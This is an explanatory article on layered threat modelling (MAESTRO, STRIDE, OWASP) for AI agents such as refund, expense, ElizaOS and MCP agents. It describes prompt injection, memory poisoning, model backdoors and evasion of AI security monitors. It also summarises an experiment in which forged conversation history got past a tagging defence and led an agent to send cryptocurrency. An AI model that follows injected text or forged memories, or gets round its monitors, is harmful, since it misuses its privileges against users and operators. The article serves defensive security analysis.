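# Case studies of layered threat modelling applied to agentic AI systems

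## What a layered threat model is and how it is applied to an AI agent

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system, ideally before an attacker does, and deciding what to do about it. In a layered threat model, the analyst divides the system into architectural layers, lists the threats in each, and traces how a failure in one layer reaches the others. Most published layered threat models of AI agents use MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a seven-layer framework released in February 2025.

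### An agent and its parts

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often with memory between tasks. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent's software assembles a text for the model from the shop's standing instructions (pay small refunds, pass large ones to staff), the customer's message, relevant passages retrieved from the returns policy, and notes from earlier contacts with the customer. The model produces either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the order. If the model requests the look-up, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model requests the payment tool, and the software issues the refund and saves a note about the case.

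That gives five parts: the model, its instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the memory, and document retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes much the same parts. It also notes that most deployments build these capabilities into a single application rather than running them as separate services. So the layers are an analyst's way of dividing an agent, and the software itself may not separate them.

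### Threats, and the boundaries they cross

The possibility that the refund agent pays the same claim twice is a threat, whether or not anyone has made it happen. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability when someone reproduces the weakness in a named system or version. A threat model on its own only identifies threats, so the shop can't tell from a list of forty how many would work.

Most of the entries sit at a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that should not trust each other without a check. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, places such a boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties with different privileges or different claims to trust. The refund agent has several. The customer's message and the retrieved policy passages enter the model's text from outside, old notes enter a new session from memory,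 and a payment request goes out to a tool that can move money. The review also counts the boundary between an agent and the program that runs it, the boundary between two agents, and the boundary a developer crosses when installing a component from a public registry.

Prompt injection is an attack on the incoming boundaries. The attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction, such as a line in the complaint saying that staff have already approved a refund of £900. The text can also be in a document or tool output that the model processes later, and the customer may not know it is there. OWASP traces the problem to the lack of separation between data and instructions, which reach the model as one text. Database programmers had a similar problem with SQL injection and largely solved it with parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the command. Infosecurity Magazine's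 *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, an opinion article from August 2026, argues that no such repair is likely for prompt injection, because the attack exploits the model's intended function. Prompt injection is serious in an agent because of the agent's privileges. The customer can't issue payments but the agent can, so an attacker who steers the agent can use its rights. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

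Memory poisoning means planting false entries in what an agent stores and later relies on. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker inserts an incorrect refund policy into memory shared by several customer-service agents, and the other agents then apply it. In another, the attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until it records charter flights as free. The attack outlasts the original conversation and may harm a different customer weeks later.

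### STRIDE, and why agents strain it

Nearly every author in this field starts from STRIDE, an older method that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system, marks the trust boundaries, and checks each boundary for all six. At the boundary between a customer's browser and an ordinary web shop, for instance, the analyst asks whether someone could pose as another customer, change the price in transit, deny having placed the order, read a stranger's address, flood the server, or obtain staff rights.

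Threat modelling from a diagram works well for conventional software, where a programmer has decided in advance which component calls which. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) points out that with an agent, a single message may lead the model to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results elsewhere. Each action crosses a different boundary, and the model decides which ones to cross at run time, based on input that an attacker may have written. The analyst can still draw an arrow to every tool, but the arrows don't show the order or combination of calls, which may cause the harm. For example, an agent might fetch sensitive data through a call it is permitted to make and then paste it into a reply that the wrong person can read.

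*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, raises a different objection. Each element in a data-flow diagram must be a process, a data store, a data flow or an outside actor, but an agent can be all four. It may also be a trusted insider in one process and a potentially hostile outsider in another. In addition, a language model may respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once suggests, but does not guarantee, that it will pass again.

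STRIDE can still be useful for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied it to the agent runtime, the privileged program that surrounds the model and executes what it requests. Three trust boundaries dominated, and at each one the runtime takes in something it doesn't control and turns it into something privileged. Four of the six STRIDE categories applied, and the analysis produced a concrete list of weaknesses to look for in the source code. The method probably fitted because the runtime is conventional code. The difficulty in applying STRIDE to agents seems to come from the model's choices more than from agent software as a whole.

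*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but changes what they mean. Tampering now includes statistical contamination of training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model to bypass its restrictions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to agents.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposes MAESTRO, which organises threat analysis by layer. Ken Huang is a fellow of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. He first compared six existing methods and found similar gaps in all of them, with little coverage of attacks on machine-learning models, autonomous behaviour or interactions between agents. He still recommended STRIDE as a starting point, and OWASP describes MAESTRO as an extension of it. OWASP did not use MAESTRO in its own base catalogue, partly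 because a formal methodology can put newcomers off and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, which were outside the catalogue's scope.

### The seven layers

The table shows how one threat per layer from Huang's article applies to the refund agent. The components follow MAESTRO (2026), an openly licensed playbook first released on 13 February 2026. Its maintainers based it on Huang's framework and OWASP's guidance.

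| Layer | A component in the refund agent | A threat |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation models | The language model that reads the complaint | Backdoor: a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears |
| L2 Data operations | The store of policy documents that the agent searches | Compromised retrieval: an attacker plants a false policy passage |
| L3 Agent frameworks | The toolkit that turns the model's output into tool calls | Supply chain attack: a library in the toolkit contains malicious code |
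| L4 Deployment and infrastructure | The container (a packaged, isolated environment) in which the agent runs | Compromised image: the package already holds malicious code when the shop starts it |
| L5 Evaluation and observability | The logs and dashboards that staff watch | Poisoned monitoring data: false records hide improper refunds |
| L6 Security and compliance | The rules on who may approve a payment | Evasion: an attacker shapes requests so that an AI security monitor does not react |
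| L7 Agent ecosystem | Customers, the payment company, other firms' agents | Impersonation: a malicious agent poses as the courier's agent and confirms a return that never took place |

Huang lists about fifty threats in total, thirteen of them in L7. Several appear in more than one layer, such as data poisoning (L1 and L2) and denial of service (L2 through L5). Authors also differ over where a threat belongs. Huang lists tool misuse under L7, while the MAESTRO playbook puts it mainly in L3.

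Huang labels L6 "vertical", meaning that it cuts across the other six layers. For example, the rule that the agent may refund no more than £50 without a member of staff involves three of them. The payment tool has to enforce it (L3), the account under which the agent runs must lack the rights to get around it (L4), and the logs have to record whether it held (L5). An analyst who treats L6 on its own will probably miss some of these places, so it works better as a set of questions to ask about every other layer. The sources differ on what those questions cover. Huang's L6 threats all concern AI agents that serve as security tools, such as an attacker poisoning an agent's data or taking control of it. The playbook's L6 covers access control, authentication, secrets such as passwords and keys, and legal requirements. The playbook's version is far more useful for a shop that has no AI security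 agent.

Without the paths between them, the layers would do little more than sort threats into categories. Huang's article gives a short example of a cross-layer chain that runs from L4 through L2 to L1. In the shop, such a chain could begin when an attacker exploits a flaw in the container infrastructure and gains access to the running agent (L4). Because the agent can write to its own data store, the attacker can too, and adds a few hundred false records of complaints settled in full without proof (L2). Some weeks later the shop updates its model on stored cases, and the model learns that generous settlement without proof is normal (L1). Even after the engineers find the flaw and rebuild the container, the model continues to overpay.

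An analyst should check the condition that each link in the chain depends on. The agent's account must have permission to write to the store, and the model must be trained on data from the store. Many firms rent a model and never train it on their own data. For them the chain stops at L2, although the false records can still mislead the agent whenever it retrieves them. An analyst can settle this in a few minutes with the playbook's questions for L1, which include whether a provider manages the model and whether anyone can fine-tune it. Tracing such chains is the third of Huang's six steps, after dividing the system into layers and listing the threats in each.

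### Where the framework came from, and which version is current

Huang published MAESTRO on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog on 6 February 2025, building on a seven-layer reference architecture he had described earlier. Later that month, OWASP published its base catalogue of agent threats. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), dated 23 April, applied the catalogue to systems of several cooperating agents and sorted the threats by MAESTRO's layers.

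The T-numbers used in the case studies come from the catalogue, which originally listed fifteen threats. T1 is memory poisoning, T2 is tool misuse, and T3 is privilege compromise. T6 covers attacks that redirect an agent's goals, T8 covers actions that nobody can trace afterwards, and T10 covers flooding human reviewers with more decisions than they can examine. Prompt injection has no number of its own because the list treats it as a way to carry out several of these threats, especially T6. The multi-agent guide added T16 to T47.

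Threat numbers above T15 are ambiguous unless the reader knows which document they come from. In December 2025 OWASP issued version 1.1 of the base catalogue, which added T16 for abuse of the protocols through which agents communicate and T17 for supply chain compromise. The multi-agent guide had already given those numbers to other threats. Elevate Consult's *Multi Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a consultancy's summary of the guide, lists T16 as model inconsistency and T17 as semantic drift. The MAESTRO playbook's *Threat Taxonomy* page describes T16 to T47 as local to the playbook and outside OWASP's official taxonomy. OWASP (2025) also launched a separate Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December.

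In November 2026, OWASP's website still offered version 1.0 of the multi-agent guide. At least one outside paper has tried to extend it. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identified gaps in the taxonomy and proposed more classes of threat, drawing on experiments with interacting agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June with an "open peer review" tag, expands the framework from seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. A companion paper from the same day, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), describes the underlying architecture, in which layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. Concerns such as identity management and monitoring, which the first version placed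 in the vertical L6 or in L5, now have cross-cutting layers. Layer numbers therefore no longer carry over. For example, L4 is deployment and infrastructure in the 2025 framework, but in the new architecture layer 4 is in the second domain and infrastructure is in the first. The case studies below use the 2025 numbering.

### Five things that "real-world" can mean

Authors in this field are generous with the phrase "real-world", and they use it for objects that support very different conclusions.

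Threat modellers often work from a description of a design or protocol. OWASP presents its multi-agent guide as an application of the catalogue to "real-world multi-agent systems", yet the playbook's summary of the same examples, MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, cautions that they are plausible scenarios on common architectures, not accounts of incidents at named organisations. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) examines a published standard for messages between agents. The great advantage of such work is that it can identify what might go wrong in a system built as the documents describe, before anyone has written a line of code. It cannot establish whether a particular installation has the weakness.

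Leath and Huang say they scan "a real AI agent", but their target is a representative system with five tools, built the way developers commonly build agents. Because the code exists, an analyst can find out whether a path runs from a user's message to a dangerous tool with no check in between, and whether an automated scanner detects it. How far the findings apply to other agents depends on how typical the codebase is.

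A study of released software checks whether a specific version of a product has a specific weakness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, which audits agent runtimes, is an example. A confirmed vulnerability is most useful to outsiders when it is in released software, because other people can download the same version and repeat the finding, and the maintainers can fix it. The finding doesn't show how many users are exposed, because an operator may have turned off the affected feature or restricted what the agent can reach.

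Researchers who build their own system can attack it. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype agent for network monitoring at Texas Tech University and applied MAESTRO's seven layers to it. A laboratory prototype can show whether an attack works in practice and how much damage it does under controlled conditions. But the researchers also choose the defences, and a prototype with few of them will be vulnerable to attacks that a commercial product might stop.

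The last kind of case is a system in actual use, such as OpenClaw, which has made security staff worry that over-permissive agents could delete users' files on their own initiative. Only systems in use can show what has gone wrong, who was affected and how serious the harm was. The record is biased, however, because it contains only what somebody noticed and chose to report. An absence of reported incidents may mean that a threat is rare, but for a threat like T8, where the agent's actions leave no usable trace, it may equally mean that nobody could detect them.

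## Analyses made from design documents: an expense agent, ElizaOS and agent protocols

OWASP's multi-agent guide applies its threat catalogue to three systems: an agent that handles employees' expense claims; ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade on blockchains; and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The MAESTRO playbook condenses the three cases into templates. The cases are plausible scenarios, not incident reports, although one entry for the expense agent describes in the past tense how its login details ended up in a code repository. A team that reuses the template has to check whether this has happened to its own agent.

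### An agent that approves expense claims

The expense system is a single agent with document retrieval, tools and some human review. An employee submits a receipt with a short description. The agent retrieves the relevant passages of the company's expense policy, decides whether the claim qualifies, and uses a service account (a login for software) to enter approved claims in the accounting system. The scenario does not specify which claims reach a person, so it is unclear how much the human review helps.

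Because a language model's answers can vary, the agent may approve a receipt one day and flag the same receipt the next. The guide calls this model inconsistency (T16). It can be unfair to employees, and a dishonest employee can exploit it by resubmitting a rejected claim. If the agent wrongly approves a particular bad claim one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. Ordinary code outside the model can fix this by storing each decision with the merchant, date and amount, and returning the same decision whenever the receipt is resubmitted.

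Semantic drift (T17) can lead the agent to approve a wrong claim even when nobody is dishonest. The agent searches a vector database, which stores each policy passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning and returns the passages closest to a query. Suppose the finance department cuts the hotel limit from £200 to £150 a night and publishes the new policy, but nobody rebuilds the database. The agent retrieves the old passage and approves a room at £180. Every component has worked as its developers intended, and the log shows a decision that cites a genuine company document. An auditor would notice the error only by comparing the passage with the current policy. If each passage carried an effective date, code could reject the expired ones before they reached the model.

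An employee can also make the search return the wrong passage by wording the description to resemble a permissive category, a threat called RAG manipulation (T18). For instance, if the employee calls a team dinner "catering for a client training workshop", the search returns the rules for workshops. Keeping the database up to date doesn't help, because the passage is valid but irrelevant.

In T19 (unintended workflow), the agent goes from gathering data to approving the claim without validating it. The MAESTRO playbook attributes this to a framework that allows steps to run out of order. An analyst can check the design documents for what enforces the order. If the only safeguard is a system prompt instruction to validate before approving, the model may skip the step by mistake or because of text someone has written to make it do so. If the approval function refuses to run without a validation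 record, and separate code writes that record, skipping the step produces an error instead of a payment. The playbook concludes from all three cases that preventive controls should sit outside the model and not depend on its compliance.

The remaining entries are closer to conventional security problems. Someone who finds the service account's credentials in a code repository (T22) can enter claims in the accounting system directly, without deceiving the agent. A compromised agent might delete only the log entries that incriminate it (T23), leaving an audit trail that looks complete. The policy engine might apply the company's default limits to someone whose department has stricter ones (T24). A designer can address the agent's part in T23 from the start by specifying that its account cannot delete logs.

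The most dangerous pattern in the case, according to the playbook, is a chain that starts in the model (L1), passes through retrieval (L2) and ends in a tool call (L3). For example, an employee might claim £90 for a taxi home after a late meeting. The model invents a company rule that taxis after 9 p.m. qualify up to £100. The agent then searches the policy database for support, using words from the invented rule. The database returns the nearest match, a passage about staff who escort clients home after evening events. The model treats this passage as confirmation, and the agent approves the claim.

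Developers often add retrieval to stop a model from inventing things, so the failure is easy to overlook. Retrieval works as a check only if the search is independent of the claim being checked. In the taxi case, the query came from the invented claim, and a similarity search will usually return something that resembles its query. The agent's record then contains a quotation from a real policy, which makes the decision look better supported to a hurried reviewer than it would without one.

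The chain depends on three conditions, all visible in the design: the model writes its own search query, the search returns a passage even when the match is poor, and the approval tool accepts the model's verdict. A designer could prevent it by building the query from the claim's category, date and amount, or by keeping the spending limits in an ordinary table that the approval tool consults. The second option seems stronger because it still works when retrieval goes wrong for some other reason. The design doesn't show how often an expense agent invents a rule and then finds support for it, and nobody has measured it. The playbook's ranking of the chain as the most dangerous is a judgement about its structure. To learn the rate, a team would have to run the agent on claims with known answers.

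### ElizaOS and payments that nobody can reverse

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency, post on social media and analyse market data. Developers extend it with plugins, add-on programs that give an agent new actions. A wrong payment by one of these agents can rarely be recovered, whereas an employer can deduct a wrongly paid taxi fare from the next salary.

Two of the MAESTRO playbook's findings form an attack chain. A malicious third-party plugin steals the agent's credentials (T29), including the private key to its wallet, and the thief uses the key to drain the funds (T34). A private key is the secret number that authorises payments from a blockchain account. The network accepts any transaction signed with it, even if the signer is not the owner.

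In the runaway agent scenario (T32), a bug or a manipulation traps the agent in a loop, and it submits one transaction after another. Each costs a network fee and may carry out a trade that nobody wanted. Emergent collusion (T38) involves several agents, none of them faulty. For example, many agents might each have a rule to sell a token when its price falls by 5%. One large sale triggers some of them, and their sales push the price down further, which triggers the rest. The label is a little misleading, since the agents never communicate or agree. Tests of a single agent wouldn't reveal the problem. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* uses the same label for a different problem, in which agents approve each other's output to keep their scores up, and rates OWASP's coverage of it as partial.

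Security controls can prevent a harm, detect it or correct it. Detection is useful mainly because somebody can act on the alarm by freezing an account or reversing a payment. On a blockchain, no bank can reverse a confirmed transfer, so an alarm can help protect only the money that remains. The playbook therefore calls for hard spending limits and circuit breakers, which halt an agent when its activity passes a threshold.

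For example, an agent limited to 0.1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) per transaction can still lose 18 ETH if it makes 60 transactions an hour in a loop and staff take three hours to notice. The per-transaction limit does not restrict how many transactions the loop makes. A daily cap of 2 ETH would limit the loss to 2 ETH a day, however long staff take to notice.

Where the limit is enforced also matters. A cap in the agent's own software will stop a runaway loop, but a thief who has the private key can sign transactions on another computer without using that software. To protect against key theft, the account itself has to enforce the limit, for example through a wallet program that runs on the blockchain and refuses payments above the cap. Keeping little money in the agent's wallet has a similar effect and is much simpler. A team that lists "spending limit" as the mitigation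 for the whole case could easily cover T32 and leave T34 unaddressed.

### What happened when researchers attacked ElizaOS's memory

Anyone can install ElizaOS, so outsiders could test it. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, did so in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. The paper appeared in March 2025, a month before OWASP's guide, so it is independent evidence about the same framework but not a test of the guide's predictions. It reported that agents built with ElizaOS collectively managed over $25 million.

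The researchers connected an agent to an X account, gave it an Ethereum wallet and posted a reply asking it to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent made the transfer, first on a test network, where coins have no value, and then on the main Ethereum network, where it sent real money. A simple defence stopped the attack. The researchers wrapped text from X in tags and told the model to treat the tagged text as data.

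The memory attack got past that defence. ElizaOS kept its conversation history in one database shared by all users and platforms. On the chat service Discord, an attacker sent a message containing forged conversation history in ElizaOS's own format, followed by an innocent question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the entire message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the forged history and sent the money to the attacker's address. No one on X had written anything suspicious, so the tags had nothing on that platform to mark as untrusted. The researchers confirmed the attack with a transaction on the test network.

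In a variant of the attack, Patlan and colleagues wrote the false instruction directly into the database of an agent for Cosmos, another blockchain network, and that agent also redirected a payment. Getting access to the database is much harder than sending a chat message, but they argue that it is still feasible because many operators keep the memory in online storage.

To compare planted instructions with planted memories, the researchers built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and over 500 attack cases. Instructions planted in external data almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7. Planted memories still succeeded in 55.1% of attempts against what the paper describes as the most advanced reasoning model. Further training was a better defence than warnings in the prompt. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of memory attacks cut the success rate from 85.1%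 to 1.7% across 121 such attacks on simple one-step tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The benchmark also places the false memory straight into the model's input, so it measures how often a planted memory works but not how hard it is to plant one.

The experiments confirm the design analysis's claims that an ElizaOS agent can lose funds without a person approving the payment, and that a plugin with access to money will act on whatever the model outputs. They don't confirm T34, because ElizaOS kept private keys and other credentials away from the model and the attacks never obtained a key. The agent made the payments itself, using its own legitimate access. A malicious plugin runs as code, so it might still obtain a key that is kept from the model, but the researchers didn't test one. They also didn't study runaway loops or market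 crashes.

Protecting the keys would not have protected the money. OWASP's base catalogue lists memory poisoning as T1, so working through the whole list for ElizaOS would have prompted an analyst to consider it. The playbook's key findings for this case concern plugins, loops, keys and collusion, so an analyst who copied only those would not have had that prompt.

The attack can also get past the recommended limits, because a cap bounds the total loss but a redirected payment can be of normal size. To stop such a payment, code outside the model has to check the recipient, for example by showing the user the address that the wallet is about to pay. Patlan and colleagues themselves call for integrity checks on stored context, so that only verified entries can influence a payment.

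### The Model Context Protocol

In MCP, a server offers tools, data and prompt templates, and a client inside the agent's application connects to the server to use them. A shop could make its payment system available through an MCP server, and any agent with an MCP client could then request refunds without custom code.

The MAESTRO playbook lists six threats for this arrangement. In client impersonation (T40), an attacker's program connects to the server as if it were the agent's client and uses the tools with the server's permissions. In network exposure (T43), the server has been deployed without a firewall, so strangers can reach it. If the shop's payment server has both weaknesses, an attacker can find it on the network, connect and request refunds. The attack does not involve a language model, so it needs no prompt injection, and the agent's safeguards, such as careful instructions or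 a filter on customers' messages, do not affect it. A team that thinks of agent security mainly as a matter of the model's behaviour can easily miss this chain.

In a rogue server attack (T47), the attacker runs a server that imitates a legitimate one, and the agent connects to it. The attacker can collect whatever the agent sends, such as customers' names and order numbers, and can return false results. Those results become part of the model's input, so the attacker can also use them for prompt injection.

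Since either side may be an impostor, the playbook asks for mutual authentication, in which client and server each prove their identity. It also recommends treating every server as a trust boundary. Authentication does not prevent a genuine server from changing its behaviour. The playbook's MAESTRO taxonomy page describes such a case, outside the numbered threats, as tool description poisoning or a "rug pull". A server's operator waits until the user has approved a tool, then rewrites the description that the model reads when deciding how to use the tool. A client could guard against this by storing the approved description and asking for approval again when the text changes.

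The other three threats don't need an attacker. An agent may call tools so often that it exceeds its budget or overloads the server (T39). The client and server may interpret a parameter differently (T41). For example, a £40 refund becomes 40p if the agent sends the amount in pounds and the server reads it in pence, or £4,000 if the units are swapped. Clients sharing a server may interfere with each other's data (T42).

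An analyst can settle much of T41 from the specification alone, since the schema either states the unit or does not. T43 cannot be settled from any version of the protocol, because it depends entirely on how a particular team sets up its network. Client authentication falls between the two, because a standard can offer or require a mechanism that a developer then configures badly. The playbook lists the MAESTRO source documents with dates, and its MCP analysis rests on the specification of 26 March 2025, so anyone who reuses the threat list should check the authentication entries against the revision that their own software implements.

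### What a protocol or a vendor's interface leaves unknown

Two articles on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog apply MAESTRO's layers to documents describing an interface and a protocol. *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang, 2025) examines an interface developers use to build agents on OpenAI's models. The interface keeps track of a conversation, provides tools such as web search and file search, and lets the model request functions in the developer's own code. Huang calls his analysis a theoretical exercise. Five weeks later, Huang and Habler applied the layers to Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which standardises how one agent hands work to another. Both articles number their threats by layer, so their T3.2 is the second threat in L3 and is unrelated to OWASP's T3.

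In A2A, the agent requesting a task (the client) first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a public file at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the required authentication method. The client then sends a task with an identifier it chooses, and the other agent returns progress reports and results. If the other agent needs more information, the client sends it under the same identifier.

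Both articles place their subject mainly in L3, the agent framework. The table shows what that leaves for somebody else to fill in.

| Layer | Responses API | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation models | The developer chooses the model and its settings; OpenAI controls the training, which the developer can't inspect | Each operator chooses a model, and the other side may not know which |
| L2 Data operations | The developer supplies the files and must control who can change them | The protocol defines the parts of a message; each operator has its own data stores |
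| L3 Agent frameworks | OpenAI provides the interface; the developer writes the functions and must check the arguments | The protocol defines cards, tasks and messages; each operator writes or installs the software that handles them |
| L4 Deployment and infrastructure | OpenAI runs the service out of sight; the developer hosts the application around it | Each operator hosts its own agent |
| L5 Evaluation and observability | OpenAI returns usage figures, errors and request identifiers; the developer must record and monitor them | Each operator keeps its own logs |
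| L6 Security and compliance | OpenAI provides authentication and rate limits; the developer decides who may do what | The card states the authentication method; each operator sets its own access rules |
| L7 Agent ecosystem | Relevant only if the developer connects several agents | The operators together determine which agents take part and whom they trust |

The gaps in these threat models have different causes. OpenAI knows how it protects the model and data centre behind the Responses API, but developers don't, and Huang describes the weaknesses in L4 as largely opaque to users. Developers can ask the vendor for assurances and plan for an outage, but they can't complete that part of the threat model themselves. For the A2A specification, the equivalent information doesn't exist until somebody chooses a model and a host, and that person can then analyse it. When two companies are involved,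 each can analyse its own half. Neither sees the other's model, data or logs, so an attack chain that starts in one company's data store and ends in the other's payment tool may be missing from both threat models.

Huang's article is most useful where it divides the defensive work between OpenAI and the developer. Protecting against poisoned training data is mainly OpenAI's job, and the developer can do little more than test the model for odd behaviour. The developer is responsible for checking the arguments of a tool call before running it, which Huang calls critical. Some threats require action from both. For example, each response has an identifier that lets the next request continue the conversation, and an attacker who guessed one might enter someone else's conversation. OpenAI has to make the identifiers unguessable, and the developer has to keep them private. A team could turn such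 a list into a table of responsibilities before writing any code.

The proposed defences vary in strength, and the documents contain little guidance on choosing among them. Huang suggests countering prompt injection by filtering suspicious keywords and telling the model never to follow user instructions that conflict with its rules. The second measure depends on the model's compliance, which the MAESTRO playbook warns against. Checking tool arguments is more reliable, though it works best against malformed requests. If a customer has tricked the agent into refunding a real £40 order, the amount, order number and account are all valid. The code has to check whether the customer is entitled to the refund, which can only be determined from the shop's own records.

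For A2A, Huang and Habler propose ten measures against one threat, a malicious server that poses as a trusted company's server. They range from certificates on both sides to decoy servers that attract attackers. A company can't adopt one of the measures, a public log of Agent Cards, on its own, because a new authority would have to vouch for each server before its card could enter the log.

The risk ratings are the weakest part of both articles. The threat of a malicious server is rated "High", based on medium likelihood and potentially very high impact, but the likelihood of an attack can't be judged from a protocol alone because it depends on who uses the protocol, for what, and behind which defences. Both articles rate model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, as "Medium", with medium likelihood for the Responses API and low likelihood for A2A. A team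 should probably discard these ratings and make its own once it has a system to rate.

### What an analyst can settle before anyone writes code

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the protocol's mechanics in more detail and shows that an analyst can identify specific threats from a specification. In Agent Card spoofing, for example, an attacker publishes a forged card at a web address that resembles a real company's, and a client that finds it sends confidential tasks to the attacker. The paper assigns this threat to L3 and L4 because the remedy involves both the protocol software and control of web addresses.

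The other threat is task replay, which the paper assigns to L3 and L2. An attacker captures a valid request and sends it again, and the server carries out the task twice. A courier's agent, for example, might dispatch a second van. A2A encrypts its traffic, so an attacker would usually have to take the request from a log or a compromised machine. To detect replays, the server needs a separate mark on each message, such as a number that the client uses only once. Rejecting any task identifier the server has seen before would break the protocol, because a client legitimately reuses the identifier when it supplies further information. An analyst can work this out from the description of the message flow before release, after which a fix would require changes to both the client and server software.

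From a design document, an analyst can show that a sequence of permitted steps leads to harm, that the design has no control at a given boundary, or that a proposed control would fail. Unlike the results of testing one installation, these conclusions hold for every system that follows the document. They can also become testable requirements. For example, a tester can later check the requirement "The approval tool refuses any claim without a validation record" by submitting such a claim.

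In *AAGATE*, Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) applied MAESTRO to the design of their own platform for supervising agents, also called AAGATE. They first assigned the platform's components to the seven layers. For example, they put the locally hosted language model in L1, the long-term memory database in L2, and the directory where agents register their identities in L7. They then matched threats in each layer to controls.

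Their most important control is a single gateway for everything an agent does outside the platform. The agent places a request in a queue. The gateway checks it against rate limits and lists of permitted actions, carries it out if it passes, and records the request and the response. Network rules block every other way out. The gateway belongs to L7, but one of the threats it addresses, tool misuse, is in L3. Design analysis is a good time to make this sort of decision, because adding a gateway to a diagram takes almost no work, while removing direct connections from finished agents would mean rewriting them.

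The exercise is much less useful as evidence that the platform is secure. Huang devised the framework and led the paper, and the authors found a matching control for the threats in every layer. They support each match by explaining what the component should do, and report no results from attacks. Several of the controls also rely on language models. A monitoring agent uses a different model to review what the working agents plan to do, and another model translates written regulations into machine-readable rules. Text that misleads a working agent may also mislead its monitor, and a mistranslated rule would apply to every agent on the platform.

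An outside reviewer would probably start with the gateway. It stores the long-lived tokens the platform uses to get access to outside services, so an attacker who controlled it could reach all of those services and also write the record of what had happened.

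## An automated scan of agent source code

A design document can reveal that nothing will limit how much a model can pay. Once developers have built the agent, someone has to check the code for the same gap, and check again whenever the code changes. Steven Leath, an application security engineer, wrote an open-source scanner called TITO (Threat In, Threat Out) to automate these checks. Leath and Huang described it on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog on 11 February 2026.

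### How TITO builds a threat model

TITO reads the source code in a repository without running the program (static analysis). It first lists the program's assets, such as databases, secrets and network interfaces, and the data flows between them. It then searches for code patterns typical of agents: calls to a language model, a registry of tools, a loop that calls the model, a memory store, and messages between agents. It assigns each pattern to a MAESTRO layer. In the shop's refund agent, for example, the call that sends a complaint to the model would belong to L1, and the code that turns the model's output into a payment request would belong to L3.

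TITO then traces where the data at each of these points came from and where it goes next. When a program runs a shell command with a variable argument, an ordinary scanner reports a possible command injection. Leath and Huang consider that report correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the model that chose the argument. TITO had the same limitation before Leath added MAESTRO: it flagged a database query as a possible SQL injection without detecting that the query's parameters came from the model's tool call.

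Each finding also gets a category from STRIDE-LM, which adds lateral movement (spreading from one system to another) and malware to the six STRIDE categories. *TITO*, the documentation Leath publishes under his GitHub name, Leathal1, lists keywords, standard weakness numbers, and tactics from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, as evidence for a category. Keyword matching is fast, but it can go wrong when a name is misleading, for example if a function called `check_refund` doesn't check anything.

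### Nine threats in three seconds

Leath and Huang ran TITO on an assistant with five tools, which run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database, and send notifications to outside services. Users reach the assistant through a chat interface, and it stores their conversations to retrieve later as memory. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats.

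The main finding was a critical exposure of the assistant's OpenAI API key, the secret that gives it access to OpenAI's models. The key goes from the configuration into the header of a request to an external address. According to Leath and Huang, every scanner catches this. That seems overstated, since Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, detected only one of 12 credential flaws when Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested it in *Agent Audit*. The finding may be a false alarm, because any program that uses OpenAI's API has to send its key in a request header, and Leath and Huang don't say whether the address belonged to OpenAI.

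In the second finding, a user's text goes straight into the messages for the model, and the model's output goes to a dispatcher, which runs whichever tool the model requests without checking permissions. A user who gets the model to request the right tools can therefore run commands on the machine, change the database, and send data out through the notification tool. An ordinary scanner may well find the shell call, but it usually can't connect the call to the chat message because the connection runs through the model. The stored conversations add a risk of memory poisoning.

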